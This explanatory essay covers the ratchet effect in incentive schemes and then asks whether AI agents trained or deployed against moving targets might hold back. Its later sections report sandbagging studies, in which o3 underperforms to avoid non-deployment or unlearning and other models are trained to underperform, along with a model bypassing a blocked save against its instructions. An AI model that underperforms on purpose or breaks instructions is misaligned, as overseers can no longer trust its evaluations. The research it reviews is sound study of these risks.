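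Bojilov and colleagues calculate that eliminating supervisors' ratcheting would raise sales by 34 to 39%. They treat this as an upper limit because a company could hardly promise never to use past sales again.

They also divided the supervisors into four equal groups, from the most lenient to the harshest. In their preferred comparison, the gain from the switch was 69% larger in the second group than in the first, 28% larger in the third than in the second, and only 8% larger in the fourth than in the third. They concluded from this that the first bit of ratcheting causes most of the damage. But when they used only the sales forces that had merged, the second and third groups gained about equally and the harshest group gained much more. Both comparisons show a large increase from the first group to the second, but the pattern after that is uncertain.

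### Slowing down near the goal

Daily records from March 2017 to June 2019, when everyone worked under the formula, show that people sold less as they approached their monthly goal and less still after they had passed it:

| Share of the monthly goal already sold | Daily sales compared with days below 80% |
|---|---|
| 80–90% | 8.3% lower |
| 90–100% | 11.8% lower |
| 100–110% | 18.1% lower |
| 110–120% | 23.4% lower |
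| Over 120% | 27.0% lower |

Bojilov and colleagues allowed for the day of the month and for differences between people and products, and they interpret the slowdown as a response to ratcheting. But the formula alone doesn't explain the pattern, because a case of beer adds the same amount to later goals whether the salesperson sells it before or after reaching this month's goal. The pay curve probably matters too. As it flattens towards the cap, an extra case earns less now but raises later goals by just as much. A salesperson who starts the month very well may also have fewer customers left who need stock.

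In a document for negotiations with CCU in 2017, union leaders described the company's goal-setting as a "brake on sales", although a union that wants lower goals has an interest in saying so.

An earlier experiment at the same company tested how people respond when a goal changes for reasons unrelated to their own sales. In 2013, when supervisors in the four regions studied still set goals by judgement, Brahm and Poblete arranged for CCU to alter the goals for wine and spirits. In August, two regions got a 15% higher goal for wine and a 15% lower one for spirits, and the other two got the opposite. In September, the two pairs of regions swapped adjustments. The salespeople didn't know about the experiment.

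Because pay depended on sales as a share of the goal, each bottle sold added more to a salesperson's pay when that product's goal was lower. A salesperson who ignored the future would therefore push the product with the lower goal. One who expected a strong ratchet would avoid beating that goal, because doing so would raise the next one. She would sell only what each goal required, and so sell less of the product whose goal had fallen.

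On average, the 53 salespeople did not respond at all, but the direction of their response depended on how much their supervisor ratcheted. Brahm and Poblete estimated that, under a supervisor who never ratcheted, a 10% rise in the wine goal relative to the spirits goal would reduce wine sales relative to spirits by 10.4%. Under a supervisor who carried over the whole gap, the same rise would increase them by 7.3%.

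The result is only suggestive, because the salespeople worked under just nine supervisors. In a simple test, the probability of seeing so large a difference by chance was 4%, but it rose to 14% when the researchers allowed for similarities among people with the same supervisor. The researchers also found that people in their first year behaved as if there were no ratchet. About 60% of new staff left each year, compared with 3% of established staff, so many newcomers had little reason to worry about later goals. They may also not yet have learned how their supervisors behaved.

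### School targets that follow the pupils

A school's test results depend heavily on how much its pupils already know. A fixed target therefore favours schools with well-prepared pupils, and many American states have based targets on pupils' earlier scores instead. In the 1996–97 school year, North Carolina began paying a bonus to the principal and all the teachers of any school that beat such a target. Good teaching in one grade therefore raised the target for the next grade.

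Macartney (2016), in *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability*, tested for a ratchet effect by comparing schools that end at different grades. When a school ends at grade five, good grade-five scores raise the target for the pupils' next school, whereas a school that continues to grade eight has to meet the higher target itself. Grade-five teachers in schools that end at grade five should therefore have more reason to do their best, much like a factory manager in his last year.

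Teaching differs from selling beer because its effects last. If good teaching raises a pupil's score by 10 points and 8 of them remain a year later, a target that rises by 8 doesn't harm the school. If the target rises by 9, the school starts the year one point behind. In Macartney's model, teachers hold back only if good teaching raises the target by more than it raises the pupils' later scores.

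After the bonuses began, grade-five scores rose by 8.8 points in the schools that ended at grade five and by 7.3 points in those that continued to grade eight. The gap between the two groups' gains was 0.1 points in grade three, 0.4 in grade four and 1.5 in grade five. The theory predicts that the gap will widen in this way as the shorter schools approach their final grade.

Before the bonuses, about 94% of the longer schools were in small towns or the countryside, compared with 46% of the shorter ones. The gaps were statistically indistinguishable from zero without adjustment for differences in pupils and location. Macartney's main test therefore subtracts the gap in grade four from the gap in grade five, which removes any change that affected both grades equally, such as a decline in rural areas. The remaining advantage of the shorter schools was between 4.7 and 5.9% of a standard deviation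 in test scores. For comparison, differences between teachers account for 8 to 15% of a standard deviation in research he cites.

Macartney attributes more than half of the effect to teachers' effort. The rest appears to come from principals moving teachers between grades. If so, part of the ratchet effect changes which pupils get the best teachers, without anyone working less.

### Medicare's spending benchmarks

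The Medicare Shared Savings Program applies a similar rule to spending. Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, makes agreements with groups of doctors and hospitals called accountable care organizations. An organization receives part of the savings if its patients cost less than a benchmark. The benchmark depends on what the organization's patients cost in earlier years, and Medicare recalculates it for each new agreement period. An organization that saves money can therefore face a lower benchmark next time. The federal agency that runs the program calls this a "ratchet effect" (CMS, 2026).

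Suppose the benchmark is $10,000 per patient and an organization reduces spending to $9,500. If the next benchmark were $9,500, the organization would earn nothing for keeping spending at that level. The programme reduces this problem with a prior savings adjustment, which adds back part of the earlier savings. With the existing factor of 50% and no other adjustments, the new benchmark would be $9,750. In July 2026, CMS proposed raising the factor to 75%, which would make the new benchmark $9,875. In this simplified case, the adjustment rate λ is 1 without the prior savings adjustment, 0.5 with the existing factor and 0.25 with the proposed one.

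The regulation for agreement periods beginning in 2024 or later, in CustomsMobile's copy, also contains a regional adjustment and an Accountable Care Prospective Trend. The regional adjustment accounts for spending in the surrounding area, so the benchmark depends less on the organization's own record. The prospective trend uses forecast spending growth. If the benchmark followed only actual growth, organizations that slowed it would also slow the growth of their own benchmarks.

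But forecasts can be wrong. In *Flawed Benchmark Policy Taxes Accountable Care's Most Successful Providers* (2026), NAACOS complains that Medicare spending has grown unpredictably fast and that forecast errors could cost clinicians more than $700 million in shared savings for 2025. As a trade association for accountable care organizations, NAACOS has an interest in higher benchmarks. Still, the problem is real, because a target set without recent results doesn't account for recent changes that nobody could control.

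The rules show that benchmarks ratchet. They don't show whether doctors and hospitals hold back savings in response, or by how much.

### Warehouse rates

Warehouse software can record every item a worker handles, but constant measurement alone doesn't create a ratchet. A company could base its required rate on a time study, on the speed of other workers, or on each worker's own record. If the rate equals a worker's own speed last month, handling ten more items an hour raises her next target by ten items an hour, compared with only 0.05 if the rate equals last month's average across 200 workers, including her.

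Abeler and colleagues tested an individual rule and a group rule in two warehouse trials, but these were experimental rules and are not evidence of how other warehouse operators compute or revise their rates. A ratchet on individual workers elsewhere should be considered undocumented until a company's rules or an official investigation shows that a worker's past output raises her own target. Reports of close monitoring or very high rates don't show this.

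### Pricing programs that learn from a buyer

When a program learns what a customer will pay, she is in the same position as the efficient workshop that sold castings to the ministry. If she accepts a high price, she reveals that she values the goods, and the program will keep charging her that price.

Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013) studied this in online advertising in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*. When somebody opens a web page, an exchange may auction the advertising space within moments. Often only one advertiser bids, so the price it pays is the seller's minimum. The same advertiser may buy thousands of spaces a day, so the seller has many chances to learn how much it will pay.

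In their model, the seller announces the pricing program in advance. In each round, the program sets a price and the buyer accepts or refuses. One program they analyse starts at the highest possible price, cuts it by a fixed percentage after each refusal, and leaves it unchanged after each acceptance.

Suppose a buyer values every space at $0.80, and the price starts at $1 and falls by 10% after each refusal, over 100 rounds. An honest buyer refuses $1, $0.90 and $0.81, then accepts $0.729 for the remaining 97 rounds, and the seller earns about $70.70. A buyer who doesn't discount the future does best by refusing 23 times, until the price is below 9 cents. She then buys 77 spaces, and the seller earns only about $6.80. She misses some purchases she would have liked, but gains far more from the low price afterwards.

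A very impatient buyer can't profit from waiting so long. With a discount factor of 0.5 per round, she refuses only one more price than the honest buyer and then pays about $0.66. The seller earns about $63.

Computer scientists often judge a learning program by its "regret", the difference between what it earned and what the best single price would have earned, given how the buyer behaved. This measure would miss the revenue a seller loses when a buyer turns down prices to get lower ones later. If a buyer refuses everything above 5 cents, the best price in hindsight is 5 cents, and a program that soon settles there has very little regret. Amin and colleagues therefore compare the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from an honest buyer, and call the shortfall strategic regret.

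They designed programs that do well by this measure if the buyer discounts the future enough. As the number of rounds grows, the average loss per round falls towards zero. One of these programs alternates between trying out different prices and using the price that did best. It discourages lying by testing for longer than it would need to with an honest buyer, so a buyer who refuses good prices during the test gives up more purchases.

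Without discounting, no program can guarantee a good result. The proof starts from the fact that any buyer can imitate another. A buyer who values a space at $0.80 can accept and refuse exactly as one who values it at $0.30 would, and she then gets the same spaces at the same prices. In effect, the program offers her a menu in which each item is a number of spaces for a total payment. She can work out the menu in advance and choose the item that suits her best. Learning about her along the way doesn't help the program, because the menu already includes its response to everything she might do.

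A seller who offers a single menu without knowing how much the buyer values the space is bound to lose some revenue, because high prices drive away buyers who value it little and low prices let those who value it highly pay much less than they would. Amin and colleagues prove that for every menu there is some buyer whose full value exceeds what the seller earns from her by at least a tenth of the highest possible value. Repeating the sale doesn't help, which matches Laffont and Tirole's result for a regulator with full commitment.

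In the general result, the minimum loss depends on the buyer's patience. For any program, there is a buyer who causes a strategic regret of at least the highest possible price times one twelfth of the sum of her discount factors over all rounds. If γ is 0.99, that sum never exceeds 100, so the minimum loss is at most about 8 times the highest price, which is trivial over a million sales. If the buyer doesn't discount at all, the sum is a million and the loss is at least 83,000 times the highest price.

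The theorem concerns the worst case, so a program can still do well against a particular patient buyer. One that always charges $0.80 earns the maximum from a buyer who values the space at exactly $0.80, but only by luck. The result also assumes that the same buyer keeps returning, knows how the program sets prices and faces no rival bidders. If each buyer came only once, she would have no reason to refuse a price below her value, and the program could rely on her response when pricing later sales.

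### What automation changes

Whether a computed target discourages effort depends above all on how far an agent's own result moves its own later targets. The rules differ widely in this respect:

| Scheme | Source of the next target | Effect of an agent's result on its own later targets |
|---|---|---|
| CCU | The salesperson's past sales | Carried over in full within a year |
| North Carolina schools | The same pupils' earlier scores | Lasts only while the pupils stay |
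| Medicare | The organization's past spending, with adjustments | Partly carried over |
| Warehouse trial, individual rule | Average of the worker's own speed and that of experienced staff | Half carried over |
| Warehouse trial, group rule | Average speed of a chosen group | Very small |
| Learning price program | The buyer's past refusals and acceptances | Depends on the program |

Automation can strengthen an employer's commitment to its rules for setting goals. CCU wrote its new system into employment contracts, so a supervisor could no longer raise someone's goal sharply after one good month. But Bojilov and colleagues warn that transparency, uniform rules and formal commitment don't solve the problem if goals still depend on past performance. In Amin and colleagues' model, a patient buyer can exploit the seller's program even though the seller is completely committed to it.

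Software also makes it easy to revise a target often. Medicare waits for a new agreement period, CCU recalculates every month, and a pricing program can respond to every sale. At 1,000 sales a day and a yearly interest rate of 10%, a buyer discounts the next sale by less than one part in a million, so ordinary interest gives her almost no reason to hurry. Amin and colleagues rely on a different source of impatience, which is that an advert is worth most to a company just after somebody has looked at its product, or just before a film opens, and quickly loses value afterwards.

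A formula makes the link between today's result and tomorrow's target exact, but people may still overlook it, as most of the warehouse workers did. Buyers on an advertising exchange are less likely to overlook it because they bid through their own servers, which can analyze a published pricing rule far more thoroughly than an hourly worker would.

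## When training makes an AI agent respond to a moving target

The software that bids on an advertising exchange may hold back because its owners programmed it to. An AI agent can also learn to hold back during training, without anyone intending it. Whether it does depends mainly on which later rewards are used to evaluate each action in training.

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward for the results. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers that determine the agent's behaviour, so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. Training usually consists of many separate episodes, such as games of chess or attempts at a maths problem. To judge an action, the procedure adds up the rewards that follow it, often giving later rewards less weight, until some cutoff, usually the end of the episode. This sum is the action's credited return.

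Suppose an extra unit of work earns an agent 10 points, loses it 3 immediately, and raises later targets enough to lose it another 8. If the credited return excludes the later loss, the work counts as a gain of 7 and training makes it more common, but if the loss is included, the work counts as a loss of 1 and training makes it rarer. A factory manager thinks about next year whether or not the planners want him to, whereas training favours holding back only if the credited return includes the losses from higher targets.

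Recent experiments show that trained behaviour can follow this choice closely. In *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), models rewarded for the final outcome behaved most like a planner that considers all the remaining steps, while models rewarded after each step behaved most like one that looks a single step ahead. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) describes a training method for language models that make several attempts at a task. The method uses a separate discount factor for rewards from later attempts, and a higher discount factor encouraged more exploration.

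However, leaving out later rewards doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025), agents in simple decision problems kept exploring even when the discount factor between episodes was zero. Their early choices were partly random and became more consistent with experience. This behaviour doesn't require a plan to gain knowledge for later use, though it can look like one.

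If the best response depends on the current target, the agent must be able to observe or infer the target. The earlier agent, which earned 1 for each unit above its last result, did best by alternating between 2 units and none. If it can't remember its last result, it can only choose at random. Making 2 units half the time earns it an average of 0.5 per period, compared with 1 for strict alternation. That is still better than steady production, which earns nothing after the first period. Under Weitzman's linear rule, the best output is the same whatever the target, so an agent can learn to hold back without seeing the target.

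The agent must also try the better long-run strategy before training can reinforce it. Suppose a target falls only after three poor results in a row, and the agent produces a poor result at random one time in twenty. The chance that a given three consecutive results are all poor is 1 in 8,000, so the agent may never discover the benefit. A language model that can read the rule might try the strategy much sooner.

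### What an agent saves by holding back

Weitzman's manager holds back because effort is a burden. A program doesn't get tired, so something else has to discourage output. Designers often do this themselves by penalising long answers or slow work. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prove theorems and penalised attempts that used more than 80% of the space available for text. The penalty rose steadily from 0 at 80% to 1 at the limit, so an attempt that used 90% of the space lost half a point.

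Suppose a thorough attempt would earn an agent one extra point but add half a point in penalties. Against a fixed target, the attempt is worthwhile. But if the target moves halfway toward the agent's latest output each round (λ = 0.5) and the agent discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per round (γ = 0.9), higher future targets reduce the value of the extra point to about 0.18. That is less than the penalty, so the agent does better with a short attempt.

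A competing objective has the same effect. Suppose an agent has an hour of computing time to divide between two jobs. The first is worth 1 point a minute and the second half a point. With fixed targets, the agent should spend the whole hour on the first job. If only the first job's target follows output, a minute on that job is worth 0.18 points, and the agent should switch to the second.

An agent with no such cost has no reason to hold back under Weitzman's rule, but it may still have a reason to do so under a one-way rule, as in the alternating and creeping examples.

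### A target that moves within an episode

Suppose an agent runs a simulated shop for 50 weeks in a single episode, and each week its sales quota moves halfway towards the previous week's sales. Training also credits each week's actions with the rewards from later weeks, so the agent is in the same position as Weitzman's manager. The formula for the effective incentive applies, with the discount factor that the designers chose for training in place of the manager's patience.

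For language models, this factor is often 1. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) describes writing an answer as a process with no discounting and a single reward at the end. If the shop's designers also use no discounting, the agent resembles a manager who knows when he will retire. It keeps about 0.1% of the reward for an extra sale made ten weeks before the end, and all of the reward for one made in the last week. If sales cost the agent anything, they should stay low for most of the year and jump in the last few weeks.

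*MAGE* (2026) trains language agents against a moving target. An agent goes through several episodes, and its reward for each is its score minus its score in the previous one. Each score becomes the target for the next episode, so λ is 1. The return credited to an episode also includes discounted rewards from later episodes.

Suppose there are two episodes, the discount factor between them is 0.9, and the agent could score 5 in both. If it does, it earns 5 and then nothing. If it scores 0 first and then 5, it earns nothing and then 5, which is worth 4.5 at the start. Scoring 5 in the first episode is still better, but only by 0.5, or 10% of the 5 points. This suits designers who want the agent to use its early attempts to learn. If scoring also uses up time or tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model produces), the agent may have reason to do little until its last attempt.

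*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) describes giving some early attempts no reward as another way to encourage exploration. Combining this with a reward for improvement would be a mistake. If designers rewarded only the improvement from the first attempt to the second, an agent that scored 5 twice would earn nothing, while one that deliberately scored 0 and then scored 5 would earn 5 points.

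### Harder tasks after success

Most training consists of separate tasks, and developers often make them harder as the agent improves. Many methods compare several attempts at the same problem, so the agent learns nothing from a problem if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. *Actor-Curator* (2026) measures the strength of the learning signal as 2√(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of attempts that succeed. The signal is 1 when half of them succeed, 0.6 when 90% do and 0.2 when 99% do. A curriculum that selects problems by this measure will keep the success rate near 50% as long as harder problems are available.

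Training credits an agent's correct answer today only with today's reward. If that answer leads to a harder problem next week and the agent fails it, the failure doesn't count against the earlier answer. The discount factor between tasks is in effect zero, so the agent keeps its full incentive to answer correctly, even though, as in Soviet planning, success brings harder work and the score never improves. A deliberate mistake would lower the credited return, so training would make such mistakes rarer.

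A flat score during this kind of training is therefore weak evidence that the model is holding back. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) compares four training methods, three of which give the model varying amounts of help from a teacher. Training scores reflected how much help the model was getting, so they couldn't show which method worked best. On a fixed set of problems without help, all four methods eventually reached broadly similar scores.

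The incentive changes if designers put many tasks into one episode and adjust the difficulty from one task to the next. A wrong answer can then make later tasks in the episode easier, and training credits that answer with the rewards from those tasks, as it does with a bad week in the simulated shop.

### When one model sets tasks for another

In self-play, a model also sets the tasks. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single language model to write programming puzzles and solve them. As the solver, it earns 1 for a correct answer. As the task-setter, it earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, or 0 if the solver never succeeds. A puzzle with a 25% success rate earns the setter 0.75. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) mentions a similar scheme in which the setter plants bugs in software for the solver to repair.

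Task difficulty can follow the solver's ability very closely. In a simplified model in *DARC* (2026), the setter does best with questions that the solver answers correctly half the time. If the solver's ability rises by one point, the best difficulty also rises by one point, an adjustment rate of 1.

When one model plays both setter and solver, failing on purpose doesn't raise its total reward if the two roles' rewards have equal weight. Suppose the solver could succeed 80% of the time. The setter would then earn 0.2 and the solver an average of 0.8, for a total of 1. If the solver deliberately succeeded only 40% of the time, the setter would earn 0.6 and the solver 0.4, so the total would still be 1. But if the solver's reward had only half the weight, failing on purpose would raise the total from 0.6 to 0.8.

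Zhao and colleagues write their overall objective as a weighted sum of this kind. But in training, each response earns only the reward for the role in which the model wrote it, so a wrong answer gets no credit for the setter's gain. The method also compares rewards with a separate average for each combination of role and task type, according to *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025).

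Self-play does break down, but researchers have traced the failures to other causes. Bailey and colleagues found that over long runs the setter learned to write needlessly complicated theorems, which were hard to prove but taught the solver little. They added a third role, in which a model judged each theorem's quality. Without this judge, more than 80% of the theorems ended up with an "or" in their conclusions. The setter was manipulating a measure to raise its present reward, not to lower a later target.

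In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write programs and predict their output. Its accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67 and 71% when a filter admitted only programs that ran properly and gave the same result twice. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward they tried. The researchers blamed programs with unpredictable output and, in some versions, a reward for consistent answers, which the model could earn by repeating the same wrong answer. An observer might mistake this drop in accuracy for deliberate failure.

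Newer methods reward the setter for how much the solver learns. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes one called SOAR, in which a copy of the solver trains on a group of new tasks and the setter's reward is the copy's gain in accuracy on reference problems. *CompassPlay*'s own method estimates the value of each task without this extra training. It improved accuracy by 1.5 percentage points in coding and 2.7 in mathematics compared with the difficulty reward from *Absolute Zero*.

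Rewarding the setter for the solver's improvement could bring the ratchet effect back. If the reward ignored losses and was added up over many rounds, the setter could increase its total reward by repeatedly lowering the solver's skill and then restoring it. SOAR avoids this by crediting each group of tasks only with the gain from training on that group.

### Subtracting an average score

Many training procedures subtract an average score, which machine-learning researchers call a baseline, from each reward. If the average is 8, a result of 10 counts as +2. Once the average has risen to 10, the same result counts as 0. This adjustment doesn't weaken the incentive to do well, although it looks like planning from the achieved level.

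Suppose an agent works carefully half the time, earning a reward of 10, and carelessly the other half, earning 6. A policy-gradient method pushes the agent towards the action it has just taken, in proportion to the return credited to that action, or away from it if the return is negative. The average push towards careful work is (10 − 6)/2 = 2. If the procedure first subtracts 8 from both rewards, careful work counts as +2 and careless work as −2, so the average push is (2 − (−2))/2, which is still 2. Subtracting 100 instead gives −90 and −94, and the average push is again 2.

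The general proof is short. Let π(a) be the probability that the agent takes action a, R(a) the credited return and b the amount subtracted. The symbol ∇ stands for the change in a quantity as training adjusts the agent. The expected direction of learning is

Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) [R(a) − b] = ∇ Σ π(a)R(a) − b ∇ Σ π(a)

The probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so their sum can't change and the last term is zero. As *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, b may differ from one situation to another as long as it doesn't depend on the action. Researchers subtract b because a good choice reduces the effect of chance on learning.

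A rising average doesn't discourage the agent, because the procedure subtracts the same amount whatever the agent does next and doesn't count the increase against the earlier action that caused it. In *MAGE*, however, the agent's score in one episode lowers its reward in the next, and both rewards count toward the same return used to credit its actions, so the earlier score is a real target.

Group-relative methods, the best known of which is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compare each answer's score with the average score of several answers to the same problem. That average includes the answer's own score, so it isn't quite independent of the answer. Suppose one of four answers is correct and scores 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25, so the correct answer counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. If each answer were compared only with the other three, the figures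 would be +1 and −0.33. Including an answer's own score thus multiplies every figure by three quarters, which makes the learning steps smaller but doesn't change their direction. Han and Hu show that the factor is (G − 1)/G for G answers, and *Le Critique* (2026) also treats the difference as a harmless rescaling.

Other features of these methods can distort learning. *ViRA* (2026) notes that GRPO originally also divided by the spread of scores within the group, which biases the result. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) argues that the comparison with the group average can be misleading even without this division. Han and Hu add that subtracting a constant can matter when a slightly different version of the model wrote the answers and the procedure limits its correction for the difference. But these distortions don't penalise an answer for making later tasks harder, because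 rewards from later tasks don't enter the calculation.

### Selection among trained agents

Developers can make later rewards count again by choosing among agents after training. Suppose two agents each earn 10 for every unit above target, lose 10 for every unit below it, and pay y²/2 in computing costs to produce y units. Each agent's target starts at 0 and moves halfway to its output after each period. One agent always produces 10 units and the other always produces 1.

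After one period, the productive agent is ahead, 50 to 9.5. After ten periods, the other agent has gained 15, while the productive agent has lost a total of about 300 because its bonuses have shrunk and its costs have stayed the same. A developer will therefore keep the productive agent if they compare the two after one period, but the other if they compare ten-period totals, even if neither agent's training looked beyond the current period.

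Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, demonstrated how such an outer loop of selection can change behaviour, using much simpler agents than today's language models. Their agent played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Its reward depended on whether it cooperated or defected now and on what it had done in the previous round:

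| Previous action | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more now but reduces the next reward by 1. Cooperating is like holding back, since the agent gives up reward now for better terms later. It earns a higher discounted total if the discount factor is above 0.5. The researchers set the factor to 0, so they expected the agent to defect.

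Agents trained with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents in large populations often learned to cooperate, especially when replacements were frequent. The researchers also tried using a second layer of REINFORCE as the outer loop to raise agents' total reward over an interval. These agents cooperated only if the interval covered more than one round, as the credited-return condition predicts.

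Population-based training led to cooperation even when the interval was a single round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, and so receives a higher reward now. Selection based on current reward alone can then favour cooperation.

A similar correlation caused errors in Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards. With a discount factor of 0 and no outer loop, it learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, though only from a specially chosen starting point. A discount factor of 0 therefore makes an agent unlikely to respond to later targets, but doesn't rule it out.

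The agents in this game were tiny, and a single number determined how often each one defected. The experiment shows that selection can restore a long-run incentive, but not how often this happens with large models. Developers of large models usually compare far fewer versions, which should weaken the effect. The risk would be greater for a company that ran many automated sales agents against moving quotas and repeatedly copied whichever agent earned the most over a year.

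Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving the agents between separate copies of the game after every round, so that an agent that cooperates leaves the benefit to whichever agent takes its place. Moving the agents usually reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, and it prevented Q-learning from settling on cooperation. But agents still cooperated as much as 20% of the time when there were ten agents and selection took place after every round.

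In a more complicated simulation, programs recommended news articles and tried to predict what users would click. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also made the users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Swapping the programs between groups of users didn't noticeably reduce these changes. Krueger and colleagues think swapping is unsuitable here because the groups develop differently, so what a program learns from one group may be wrong for the next.

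## What has been observed in AI systems whose scores have consequences

An AI agent shows the ratchet effect if it performs worse because a good result would raise its next target, and recovers when its results no longer affect the target. Suppose an agent answers 1,000 customer questions a week against a fixed quota. The company then tells the agent that each week's result will set the next quota, and it answers only 800. If it goes back to 1,000 when the company returns to a fixed quota, the link between result and quota probably caused the drop.

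The company could give a second agent the same quotas each week but tell it that they don't depend on its results. If that agent slowed down just as much, the level of the quotas would explain the slowdown. The company could also announce a final week. An agent that had been holding back to keep later quotas low should then work at full speed, like a manager about to retire.

The agent may respond in this way without any training on moving targets, because a language model can read the rule for setting its target in its instructions. Saying that the agent expects a higher target means only that its behaviour depends on what the rule implies for later weeks. The ratchet effect requires this foresight, and it also requires the agent to respond by doing less or by manipulating the recorded figure, for instance by closing some questions a week late.

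No direct test of the ratchet effect in language models has come to light, either in the laboratory games economists use to study it or at companies that revise an AI agent's sales or output goals. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a related experiment by Kirshner and colleagues (2025), a repeated game in which some models acted as employers and chose a type of contract, while others acted as workers and chose how much costly effort to make. The models preferred enforceable incentive contracts to arrangements based on trust, and more deliberation brought their choices closer to what theory predicts. This suggests that models can reason about incentives, but choosing a contract is a different problem from facing a target that rises after success.

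### Promises of pay and the cost of effort

A ratchet can weaken a reward only if the reward affects performance. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 language models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and copying distorted text. Each model attempted each task 20 times. Offering pay for every correct answer made no detectable difference.

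Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, found much the same with 60 office tasks. The model completed 52 when the prompt said that its bonus and continued employment depended on success, and 54 under a neutral prompt. Chance could easily explain the difference. But almost all the failures came from 15 scheduling tasks, so the test could have missed a moderate effect.

Both experiments offered a reward for doing well now, with no later penalty for it. A model that is already doing its best can't improve to earn a bonus, but it might still do worse to avoid a later penalty, which neither experiment tested. The results do suggest that a ratchet experiment with an imaginary bonus might find no effect just because the model ignores the bonus.

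Some models behave as if they would rather avoid work. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a forum post from August 2026, describes a test in which Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to some software and save its changes. Existing errors in the code blocked the save. In 13% of attempts, the model broke its instructions and bypassed the block instead of fixing the errors. It did this less often when there were fewer errors to fix. This suggests that something like the burden of effort can influence a language model. However, the test had no later target, so it doesn't show that the model would work less in order to get an easier task later.

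### Low scores that avoid a consequence

The closest evidence concerns sandbagging, which is an AI system's deliberate underperformance on a test or task. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) recounts that van der Weij and colleagues showed models could underperform selectively when instructed to. In 2024 Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found strategic underperformance without such an instruction.

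In 2025 Apollo and OpenAI studied o3, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. The model took a multiple-choice arithmetic test. According to a document in the accompanying files, if the model scored above 50%, its developers would not deploy it and would use further training to remove its knowledge of arithmetic.

The researchers later gave figures for several versions of this scenario, each with a sample of 200. With a minimal prompt, o3's accuracy was 10.6 percentage points lower under the threat. With another prompt, it was 5.1 points lower when the only threat was that developers wouldn't deploy the model, and 14.4 points lower when the only threat was the loss of its knowledge. These averages can hide large drops in a few attempts. If a model normally gets everything right and falls to 50% whenever it sandbags, an average gap of 10.6 points means that it sandbags about one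 time in five.

The researchers found no significant gap when the consequence of a high score was a loss of points, an entry in a spreadsheet or a change in European regulation. Losing points was the consequence they tried that is most like losing a bonus. This milder penalty apparently didn't affect the model's score, although threats to its deployment or knowledge did.

The scenario tests how the model responds to a consequence that would come after the test, which takes a little foresight. But the document stated the threshold and the penalty outright. Unlike the warehouse workers, the model didn't have to work out that a good result would make later rewards harder to earn, and it never faced a second round with a higher target.

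*Propensities Please* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a model's beliefs about the consequences matter. The researchers gave a model data-analysis questions, either alone or with a note saying that high performance would count as a sign that it could sabotage research. With the note, the model underperformed on 43% of questions. After further training taught it that high scores would bring a penalty, the figure rose to 96%.

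This is strong evidence that a model can respond to a penalty it has learned to expect. It is weaker evidence about ordinary deployed models, because the researchers trained the belief into the model, and the training may also have suggested that it was supposed to underperform. A direct test of the ratchet effect would replace the penalty with a higher target, then remove that target to see whether performance recovered.

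Researchers have also trained models to hold back during reinforcement learning. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) used this method to show that models can hold back, but not that they do so on their own. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) likewise treats trained-in underperformance as an imperfect stand-in for strategic underperformance.

### Misread instructions, role-play and incapacity

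A model may score badly because it thinks its developers want it to. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt warns the model about the consequences of showing dangerous knowledge and also permits it to answer incorrectly. A model that gives wrong answers on this test may simply be doing what it thinks the prompt asks.

The same explanation is possible when the permission is only implied. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues re-examined a close variant of the arithmetic scenario with o3 and with DeepSeek R1, whose written reasoning they could read in full. R1 often took the document about consequences as an instruction to underperform. In one version, the researchers kept the same threat but presented it as text that the developers had meant to remove from the model's view, and both models stopped sandbagging. A model that wanted to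 avoid the consequence still had the same reason to sandbag, but the developers clearly weren't using the text to ask for a low score.

Researchers from the original study objected that this didn't explain all of o3's behaviour. They argued that if o3 had merely misread the document as an instruction, it should also have underperformed when the stated consequence was trivial. They also noted that o3 sandbagged under prompts that never mentioned deployment, where there was less to misunderstand. Singh and colleagues accepted that these results answered one of their objections and that they had worded their conclusion about o3 too strongly. There is good evidence that R1 misunderstood. o3 plausibly did some of its sandbagging to avoid the consequence, but the dispute shows how much a small change of wording can matter.

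*Model Incrimination* proposes a general procedure for such cases and applies it to six test environments. Investigators first read the model's reasoning to find possible explanations for its behaviour, then change one feature of the situation to see whether the behaviour changes as each explanation predicts. In a ratchet test, they would change the link between the result and the next target.

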